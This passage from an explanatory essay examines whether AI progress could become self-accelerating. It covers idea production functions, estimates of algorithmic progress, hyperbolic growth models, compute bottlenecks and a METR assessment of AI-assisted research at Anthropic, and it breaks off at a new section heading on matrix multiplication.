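In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. The power of ideas is therefore not their main question. On their view, a 32-fold and a 3,200-fold gain in effective compute could have similar effects on jobs after five years. Todd observes that AI had no large effect on output or employment by late 2026, which is consistent with slow organisational change, but also with AI not yet being reliable enough for most jobs. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because a better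 model could quickly fix the reliability problem, but organisations would still need time to change.

### An equation for new ideas

Economists describe the supply of ideas with an idea production function. Tadepalli uses a standard version:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of algorithms, and dA/dt is how much it improves per year.
- L is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
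- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is ½, they make only 1.4 times as much.
- β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ / A^β. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can produce the same percentage growth forever. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless research effort increases. Someone who thinks the easy ideas are running out expects a high β, while someone who thinks each idea leads to more expects a β near zero or even negative.

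A rises smoothly in this equation, so the equation can describe Hanson's many small advances better than a single great insight. The equation also treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that, taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

### The research behind Moore's law

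The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared Moore's law with the research that sustained it. They added up the research spending of chipmakers and their suppliers, then divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014 that number grew about 18-fold, while chip density kept doubling about every two years. A given percentage improvement therefore took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

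In the equation, growth stays constant only if A^β rises as much as L^λ. Density doubled almost 22 times in those 43 years, an increase of more than three million times. If λ is 1, A^β has to rise 18-fold, which makes β about 0.19. Each doubling of density then took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

This result can be challenged because it depends on measuring progress in percentages. Each researcher in 2014 added far more transistors per chip than a researcher in 1971. Bloom and colleagues use percentages because standard theories of economic growth assume that a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. The chip data contradict that assumption. Anyone who projects an exponential trend in AI is projecting constant percentage growth, so percentages are the relevant measure here.

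Another objection is that some of the extra spending had nothing to do with density, because chip companies also worked on speed, power consumption and new kinds of chip. This could lower the 18-fold figure considerably. But to eliminate the increase, density's share of research spending would have had to fall to an eighteenth of its 1971 level.

Duplication is harder to rule out, because competing firms often solved the same problems separately. If λ is ½, the 18-fold increase in researchers was only a 4.2-fold increase in useful effort, and β falls to about 0.1. The industry also coordinated its research to keep pace with Moore's law, so companies might have spent more than they needed to stay on schedule because they were selling more chips. The data support the claim that a doubling became more expensive, but we can't tell from them how much of the extra cost came from ideas becoming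 harder to find.

The same calculation is possible for AI, with less reliable numbers. Tadepalli's central estimates are that efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and that the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. With λ at 1, this gives a β of 0.93, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 90% more researchers. If the number of researchers stayed constant from now on, efficiency after t years would have grown by a factor of

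(1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

where g is the starting growth rate, here 0.92 a year in natural logarithms. After five years the factor is 6, compared with 100 if the trend continued.

Research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23% a year. Using that figure lowers β to about 0.22, similar to the value for chips, and raises the five-year factor to about 23. It is unclear which count is better, because published ideas can help every company, but many of the best ideas are probably secret. Tadepalli also warns that the growth rates for staff and efficiency cover different periods. Under either estimate, progress would slow substantially if research effort stopped growing.

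### How much have ideas contributed?

Some experiments have tested newer ideas without newer hardware. In 2022 Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 neural network that read handwritten digits. Modern training methods cut its error rate by 60% without making the network larger. Other researchers ran 2019 programs for a standard type of logic problem on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so new ideas had contributed roughly as much as new hardware over the two decades.

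Some fields have progressed more slowly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, many of which had hardly improved. For problems with a million items, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result in image recognition every nine months. A better algorithm and a bigger computer often achieve more together than the sum of what each achieves alone, so the credit for progress has to be spread across factors. The paper divided it between compute, data and algorithms using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could arrive. Algorithms received 25% to 70% of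 the credit and compute 30% to 55%.

Ho and colleagues applied a similar approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They modified Hoffmann's formula for loss so that a given number of weights or tokens counted for a constant percentage more each year. In the version that predicted best, the compute needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, with a confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

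Over about ten years, that amounts to a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, while the compute used for training grew about 10 million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied 38% of the combined gain. The confidence interval for that share is about 27% to 53%, so compute probably contributed more, as Ho and colleagues concluded.

The study tested about 90 versions of its formula. In some, a better algorithm changed the exponent of the scaling law, which makes the algorithm's advantage grow with compute. These versions predicted the data almost as well as the one the study used, so it couldn't determine whether a small model would also have gained 22,000-fold.

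### Gains that appear only at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training old and new designs. The old design was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The new one was the transformer, introduced in 2017, which can access all the earlier tokens directly. Today's language models are based on it.

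Gundlach and colleagues found that on very small training runs, the transformer with all its later improvements needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. On somewhat larger runs that reached a lower loss, it needed 29 times less. Most of the smaller inventions they tested, such as new ways of normalising the numbers inside a network, gave less than a twofold gain each, and as a group they gave about the same gain at every size. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM instead of the measured 7.9-fold one.

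The transformer's growing advantage follows from the scaling laws. Suppose the reducible loss falls as compute to the power 0.075 for the old design and 0.1 for the new one. If C is the new design's compute, measured as a multiple of the level where the two are equally good, the old design needs

C^(0.1/0.075) = C^(4/3)

to reach the same loss. The advantage is the ratio of the two, C^(1/3). Every thousandfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the new design's advantage by ten. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the advantage grows 1.6-fold a year, even if nobody has another idea.

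Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their measurements to the compute of leading models in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Changes that help equally at every size | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two rows depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithms. In the example where hardware stops growing, if 88% of the contribution from ideas stopped too, the gain over five years would be only 1.5-fold to 2.6-fold, instead of 32-fold to 3,200-fold. That is a pessimistic limit, because a new design as good as the transformer would help even without new hardware.

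It also makes Pachocki's avalanche harder to produce. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention of this kind may look modest or even harmful in small experiments, so researchers may need a lot of compute to recognise its value. But an AI company with very large computers could run such tests, and it might have many ideas that nobody has yet tried at full scale.

The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million weights, and the leading models of 2023 used about a million times as much compute as the smallest runs in the fit. Tadepalli cites an earlier total of 6,930, twice the current one, so the estimate is sensitive to the details. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The finding that the transformers' advantage grows with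 scale is more secure than the estimate of its size in 2023.

### Few large innovations or many small ones?

On these figures, the transformer accounted for 72% of the gain, measured in logarithms, which seems to support Yudkowsky. But much of its advantage appeared over several years as companies built larger models, which looks more like Hanson's steady progress. Forecasters who count inventions will therefore find a few large ones, even though yearly results follow a fairly smooth curve.

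We can also use these figures to estimate how much Altman's bet would matter. If a new architecture were 352 times as efficient as the transformer at today's scale, the gain would equal about two and a half years of growth at tenfold a year. That would be an enormous commercial advantage, but a one-time gain of that size would shift a long projection by less than three years. It would change the long-run picture only if the new design also had a steeper scaling law, or if such inventions became much more frequent.

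Small improvements can add up quickly when many people work on a cheap test with a clear score, as the NanoGPT speedrun shows. In this contest, programmers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss on the same eight chips. They cut the time from 45 minutes in May 2024 to just under three minutes a year later, in about 20 steps, none of which halved it. Part of the 15-fold gain came from using the chips better, and the contestants tuned everything to one small model and one target loss, so the result may not carry over to large models.

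Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* estimates the chance of sudden jumps in progress. Ege Erdil and Jaime Sevilla studied 25 contests to finish video games as fast as possible and found that successive improvements to the record shrank according to a power law. They then applied the same model to AI benchmarks. If the model holds there, about one improvement in 50 is more than ten times larger than recent ones, so the chance of at least one such jump in a dozen improvements is 1 − 0.98^12, or 22%.

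The longest-running AI benchmarks had only about a dozen improvements each, too few to confirm the pattern. A jump in a benchmark score may also come from a larger computer rather than a new idea. The result still counts against two extreme positions, because large jumps are too rare to expect on any particular test but should occur fairly often across the dozens in use.

### Why the estimates differ by an order of magnitude

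The table compares six estimates of how fast ideas improve efficiency. The first comes from the price of running AI models, and the others come from training them.

| Estimate | Growth per year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed score on a science test, without hardware gains, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 350-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 140-fold |
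| Erdil and Besiroglu, image recognition | 2.5-fold | 100-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all changes, at the scale of leading models | 2.1-fold | 41-fold |
| Patel and Han, small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 25-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, only changes that help at every scale | 1.1-fold | 1.6-fold |

On a log scale, the rate in the first row is 13 times the rate in the last. Part of the spread is ordinary uncertainty. The price estimate, for example, comes from a small set of open models over about a year and a half, and ranges from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year. The estimates also depend on assumptions, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of them could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten.

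One of these assumptions concerns how to separate algorithms from compute. The newest models usually have both better algorithms and more compute, so the two effects are easy to confuse in a statistical model. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill (2025) that correcting for this might cut the 22,000-fold gain by about a factor of ten. Even that correction would lower the share of growth from algorithms only from 38% to 32%.

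The choice of reference model can make a much bigger difference. Gundlach and colleagues consider transformers that use mixture of experts, a technique that runs only part of the network for each token. As compute grows, the efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs increases by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold. A forecaster who uses an old design as the reference can therefore measure rapid algorithmic progress during years in which nobody improves on the current one.

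The studies also count different things as ideas. Many forecasters use "algorithmic progress" for whatever growth compute doesn't explain. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that this label hides the contribution of better training text. Data brought most of the gain in Patel and Han's experiments. Their 2019 text, about 9 billion tokens, came only from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers could draw on the entire web and train programs to pick out the text that improved a model most. Choosing text this way takes ideas, but it also needs a supply of text to choose from. The LessWrong post predicts that progress will slow when that supply runs out between 2028 and 2031, although its author later admitted misreading how a paper divided the gains between data and other causes.

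The choice of row depends on what the forecaster assumes about hardware. The higher estimates are reasonable if compute keeps growing, because the gains that depend on scale will continue. If compute levels off, the past rate of algorithmic progress is probably too high, and a forecaster who still uses it is assuming that researchers will find another invention as important as the transformer.

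## Can progress that feeds on itself grow without limit?

If AI systems did the research themselves, every improvement in AI would also improve the researchers. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

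Progress that feeds on itself can still have a limit. If successive machines score 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each is better than the last, but none reaches 2. The outcome depends on how much each generation adds and how long it takes.

Ord retells a case with no slowdown that Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, worked out in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast and need only one year for the next. The one after that takes six months. Together the doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never exceeds 4, so the computers would become infinitely fast within four years.

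### How the exponent decides the outcome

Solomonoff's case is one example of growth that follows dA/dt = k × A^r, where A is capability. To solve the equation, divide both sides by A^r and integrate from a starting level of 1. For any r other than 1, the result is

A = (1 − (r − 1) × k × t)^(−1/(r − 1))

If r is below 1, the expression in the large brackets grows with time, and A stays finite. If r is above 1, that expression shrinks and reaches zero at

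t = 1 / ((r − 1) × k)

At that date A is infinite. When r is 1, the solution is the exponential e^(kt). The table uses k = 0.69, so all four curves start at a pace that would double A in a year.

| r | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 20 | never |
| 1 | 2 | 32 | 1,024 | never |
| 1.1 | 2.05 | 70 | 135,000 | after 14.4 years |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | none | none | after 2.9 years |

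The curves for r = 1 and r = 1.1 differ by less than 3% after one year, but the curve for r = 1.1 becomes infinite in the fifteenth year, while the curve for r = 1 always stays finite. When r is close to 1, small changes in r greatly change the time at which the curve becomes infinite. Lowering r from 1.1 to 1.05 delays it from 14 years to 29.

Economists' idea production function, dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β), gives a value for r. With a fixed number of human researchers, L is constant and r is 1 − β, which is below 1 if ideas get harder to find. Now suppose AI does all the research and A is its efficiency. The number of AI researchers that a company can run is then its compute, C, times A. Putting C × A in place of L gives

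dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, r is now 1 + λ − β. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies useful effort by 2^λ, but it also makes further progress harder by a factor of 2^β. Growth becomes hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β, because the extra effort then more than offsets the extra difficulty.

The two estimates of β give very different exponents. If λ is 1, the estimate of 0.19 calculated from Moore's law gives an exponent of 1.81, while the estimate of 0.93 calculated from AI companies' staff numbers gives 1.07. With people doing the research, the second estimate gives an exponent of 0.07, so growth is almost linear.

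Ord points out that this models an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, because A measures how cheaply a company can run AI workers of a fixed ability. AI could also make its successors more intelligent, so he regards the model as something of a lower limit. But it doesn't explain the growth of intelligence itself.

### Faster than any exponential, but never infinite

Economists use a power of A mainly because it is convenient. Ord replaces it with any function f(A) that stays positive, so dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the time needed to reach infinity:

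t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity is finite, the model has a singularity, meaning that A becomes infinite in a finite time. With f(A) = A² and a start at 1, the integral equals 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time. With f(A) = A and the same start, the time needed to reach a level is the natural logarithm of that level, which grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite.

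The function A × log A lies between these two. Its growth rate is log A, which rises forever, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the time to go from A₀ to A is

ln(ln A) − ln(ln A₀)

which also has no upper limit. Starting from 2.7, A reaches a million after 2.6 units of time, 10^100 after 5.4 and 10^1000 after 7.7. The first four doublings take about 0.53, 0.34, 0.26 and 0.20 units of time. Later ones keep getting shorter, but unlike Solomonoff's series, their sum grows past any number.

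Ord thinks such growth is plausible if adding researchers makes each of them slightly more productive, because they can build on one another's work. Kurzweil preferred the same formula in a 2003 exchange, partly because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. But growth could easily fall below this narrow range if researchers duplicate each other's work or new ideas become harder to find.

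A forecaster couldn't identify the right formula from a few years of data. If a measure's monthly growth rate rose by 10 percentage points every month, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would increase more than a thousandfold in a year but never become infinite. A process with weak returns now could also have much stronger ones later, so slow growth today doesn't rule out a singularity.

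Unlike exponential growth, a singularity usually remains when a forecaster changes the scale. If A becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm.

Measures that have a maximum on another scale are an exception. If a machine's average time between failures becomes infinite, its reliability has reached 100%. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics, because the infinity comes from the choice of measure.

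### Why research cycles matter

The equations above assume that every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time.

If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date, however large the gains. With f(A) = A², the continuous equation has a singularity, but if the same gain arrives once per round, A grows extremely fast and never becomes infinite. Ord proves that a singularity requires generation times that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and gains that add up to more than any finite level. The gains don't have to grow, since adding 1 each round would be enough if infinitely many rounds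 fitted into a year.

Solomonoff's example no longer produces a singularity if no doubling of computer speed can take less than a month. The doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. Four years after the start, when speed becomes infinite in the original example, only six doublings have finished, so computers are 64 times faster. From then on their speed grows 4,096-fold a year, which is still far faster than at any time in the history of computing.

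Ord thinks research cycles very likely have a minimum length. A successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades to design, and a better pretraining method takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a fixed model in seconds, but he expects the gains from that to run out quickly. He therefore finds it plausible that AI-driven growth would speed up while research cycles shorten, settle into a fast exponential once they reach the minimum, and finally flatten near a ceiling.

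This is one reason modellers who use hyperbolic formulas don't expect them to hold all the way to the date when their value becomes infinite. According to Ord, a hyperbolic model succeeds if it predicts a large part of the rise better than equally simple alternatives.

### The population formula that became infinite in November 2026

A famous hyperbolic projection reached its infinite date on 13 November 2026. In a 1960 article in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a formula to estimates of the world's population over about two thousand years:

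population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

This is almost exactly the solution of dA/dt = kA^r with r = 2. Each doubling takes about half as long as the one before it.

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
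| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

The formula did well for three decades, and if anything it was too low. Exponential growth at the formula's 1960 rate, about 1.5% a year, would have given 4.4 billion in 1990, so the formula was the better forecast over that period. It then failed quickly, and by 2025 it was too high by a factor of almost 12.

The formula's failure was visible in the growth rate before it was visible in the population. The formula's growth rate keeps rising, from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.1% in 1980 and 3.7% in 2000. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and fell below the formula's during the 1970s, about 20 years before the population fell below the formula. The population was still ahead in 1990 only because it had grown so fast earlier.

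Economists explain the good fit by a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and the resulting technology feeds more people. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that population growth over the very long run was roughly proportional to the number of people alive. The loop depended on people using their extra wealth to raise more children. In the twentieth century, parents chose smaller families as incomes, education and access to contraception increased. Technology kept improving but no longer raised the birth rate.

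The formula would eventually have failed because there is a minimum time between human generations. From May 2025, it required the population to double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. But population growth had stopped following the formula about half a century earlier, for an unrelated reason. A known minimum generation time therefore gives only the latest date by which a hyperbolic formula must fail. For AI, the corresponding question is whether companies will keep putting their gains back into research, and whether those gains will keep speeding it up.

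### Doublings that each take 10% less time

In April 2025 a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends with superintelligent AI. One of the models behind it extended METR's time horizon. In its accelerating version, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes D months, the total is

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D / (1 − 0.9) = 10D

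Infinitely many doublings therefore take ten times as long as the first. The next table starts with a horizon of one hour and a first doubling that takes four months.

| Horizon | Doublings shrink by 10% | Every doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 working year | 27 months | 44 months |
| About 2,000 working years | 36 months | 88 months |
| About 4 million working years | 39 months | 132 months |
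| Infinite | 40 months | never |

The horizon takes more than two-thirds of the time to grow from an hour to a working year, and the formula then reaches infinity in about another year. This is less absurd than an infinite population, because an infinite horizon doesn't require infinite ability. But the 10% is an assumption, and the date depends heavily on it. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the formula would reach infinity in 80 months instead of 40.

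The blogger titotal criticised the model in June 2025, objecting among other things that the current horizon made little difference to the forecast. In the example above, lowering the starting horizon from an hour to one second would delay the working-year horizon by only nine months. If every doubling took the same time, the delay would be almost four years. The date when the horizon becomes infinite wouldn't move, because it depends only on the length of the first doubling and the 10% by which each doubling shortens.

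Past data were little help in choosing between the curves. On METR's chart, the horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to an hour in early 2025, six years later. With constant seven-month doublings, that rise would take a little over six years. With shrinking doublings, traced backwards from a four-month doubling, it would take about seven. The constant rate is closer, but METR's margins of error are large enough to allow either.

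More recent figures don't show a steady 10% reduction. METR measured a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, and the figure reported in the autumn of 2026 was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The two measurements used different tasks, so the difference doesn't prove that the acceleration stopped. But if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the doubling time should have fallen below 60 days after four more doublings.

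In December 2025, the forecasters replaced the model with one that relates the horizon to effective compute instead of dates alone. Its forecast for when AI would automate all coding was about three years later than the original's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam still counts the group's more recent updates among the forecasts of a singularity fairly soon. If he is right that benchmark horizons exaggerate what AI can do in real research, a date based on them would be too early even if the curve had the right shape.

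### Can more AI researchers replace experiments?

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress keeps accelerating while the amount of hardware and human labour stays fixed. As software becomes more efficient, more AI systems can work as researchers, but they have to test their ideas on the same fixed supply of computers.

The outcome depends on how well research labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose a laboratory uses compute and labour equally, then gets 100 times as much labour with the same compute. If σ is 2, its research output rises 30-fold and would keep rising with more labour. If σ is ½, output rises only 1.98-fold, and even unlimited labour could not more than double it.

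Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* how this changes the condition for an explosion. With σ above 1, growth explodes if λ is greater than β, as in Ord's equation. With σ below 1, it explodes only if β is negative, meaning that each idea makes the next one easier to find. In that case a constant number of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

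They estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that suggests compute and labour can replace each other. This method gave a σ of 2.58, high enough for an explosion to be possible.

But larger models also need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of its leading models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they also get more experiments.

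The two estimates lead to opposite forecasts, and the data, 27 yearly observations from four companies, are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

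Progress also depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If AI found a way to predict a large model's behaviour from tests a thousandth of the size, the same computers could run a thousand times as many tests. That would be a one-time gain unless the method kept improving. And some of the most important inventions show little of their value in small tests, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the transformer.

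### How close is software to the threshold?

Tadepalli asks whether AI labour could sustain an explosion if experiments were not a constraint. He separates AI's efficiency from its capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks it can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough to sustain the explosion.

If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks that AI can't do. With Tadepalli's central value for how well research tasks can replace one another, automating half of them would raise research output at most sixfold, even if the AI had unlimited computing power. Automating 90% would raise it at most about 370-fold. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but a company has to spread the same number of AI workers across them.

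Tadepalli estimates a return for each of the two kinds of improvement. The return is the number of times that improvement doubles when total research effort doubles once. An explosion can happen only if both returns are above 1.

| Return | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
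| Both together | – | – | 49% |

The capability figure comes from METR's time horizons and the lengths of its test tasks. It depends on the assumptions that longer research tasks follow the same pattern as METR's software tasks and that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon. The efficiency figure is efficiency growth (0.92 a year in natural logarithms) divided by research staff growth (0.86).

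Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He warns that this does not mean an explosion has a 49% probability, because he chose the ranges of values to cover the published evidence, which comes from past rather than current AI development. He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

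Even above the threshold, an explosion can be slow to develop. Suppose AI takes over all the research today, hardware stays fixed, twice the labour produces twice the progress (λ = 1), and efficiency starts out growing 2.5-fold a year. Ignoring the capability condition, the equation then gives these results:

| Efficiency return | Efficiency after five years | Infinite date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5-fold | never |
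| 1.07 | 240-fold | after 17 years |
| 2.52 | none | after less than 2 years |

In the middle row, five years of AI research increase efficiency 240-fold, compared with 100-fold if it kept growing 2.5-fold a year. The difference is about one extra year of progress, far less than the jump within weeks that Yudkowsky described in 2008. The last row, which is within the range Tadepalli gives, would come much closer to that jump.

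The central estimate also depends on two disputed figures. If research effort grew by 23% a year, the rate measured for technical staff across the sector, the efficiency return rises from 1.07 to about 4.4. If efficiency grows by a factor of only 1.1 a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for improvements that help at every scale, the return drops to about 0.1. Their figure deserves more weight here than in ordinary forecasts because a software explosion by definition involves no new hardware.

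Tadepalli collects other estimates of the return to software research, with central values between 0.8 and 4. These include 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 to 1.3 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Most of the estimates use training efficiency, but Tadepalli gives more weight to the cost of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a company can afford to run. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is much more sceptical, and estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

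If Naam means that each improvement leads to further improvements a tenth to a fifth as large, the feedback adds little. If the fraction is a fifth, the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, or 1.25 times the original improvement. If it is a tenth, the total is about 1.11 times. AI could then speed up research indefinitely without causing an explosion, because people and new hardware would still have to provide the original improvements.

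Tadepalli's model also omits some routes to an explosion. It always leaves a share of tasks to people, so it doesn't cover what would happen after full automation. In the model, an AI with much better judgement than any person about which research to pursue counts only as a more efficient worker.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most detailed outside study of this feedback so far. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data, including test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

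They found that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). This fits their overall estimate that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI's help with research. In findings that thezvi quotes, they saw no major bottleneck likely to prevent further progress within 12 months, though their view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

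Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, agreed that this makes METR's work harder to verify, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He said revealing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors a road map.

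The test scores that METR did publish allow a smaller estimate of the speed-up. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Rodriguez reports Ord's argument that allowing for this jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had other, more important reasons for its conclusion, and that the scores were only the part Anthropic left in. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result when he checked it against public data, but said he came away convinced.

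Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's own reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the change look larger than it was. But further automation could make the current estimate too low for the months ahead.

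If the index used to rise by 14 points a year and now rises by 27, its pace has roughly doubled, but it still follows a straight line rather than exploding. For growth to feed on itself without limit, the speed-up has to keep increasing. Rodriguez describes how that might look, with two years' worth of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. This is Solomonoff's series again, and METR has measured only its first step.

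#### Productive staff and scarce experiments

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for their own work. Those using its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. Code is easier to count, and Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

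If the employees are even roughly right, something other than labour is holding the company back. In the example where σ is ½, 12 times as much labour with the same compute gives 1.85 times the research output, close to the measured speed-up of 1.9. More labour could then add very little, because output can't more than double. The match is a coincidence, since the example assumes equal shares for labour and compute, and Anthropic's compute was growing. But the calculation shows that a twofold speed-up, which could be the start of an explosion, could also be close to the most that extra AI labour can achieve. METR did not find a bottleneck, but it was so uncertain that this is only weak evidence against such a limit.

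Growing hardware also complicates the comparison with a software explosion. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, sceptics pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Both can be true, because the company also needs compute for experiments and for running its AI researchers. The study therefore shows how fast AI-assisted research goes at a company that keeps adding computers, but not how fast it would go if the company stopped adding them.

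Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of its progress. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. In an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the latest gains.

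The work behind the latest gains may have changed between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term more loosely. But both accounts could also be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort every year to maintain its pace. AI could provide that extra effort and be a major cause of the gains, while the index keeps rising at the same rate.

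## What ceilings are known, and how far off are they?

No amount of hardware, money or intelligence can overcome a limit that has been mathematically proven. Mathematicians have found few such limits on what AI systems do, but one applies to matrix multiplication, the operation that neural networks use most.

### The exponent of matrix multiplication

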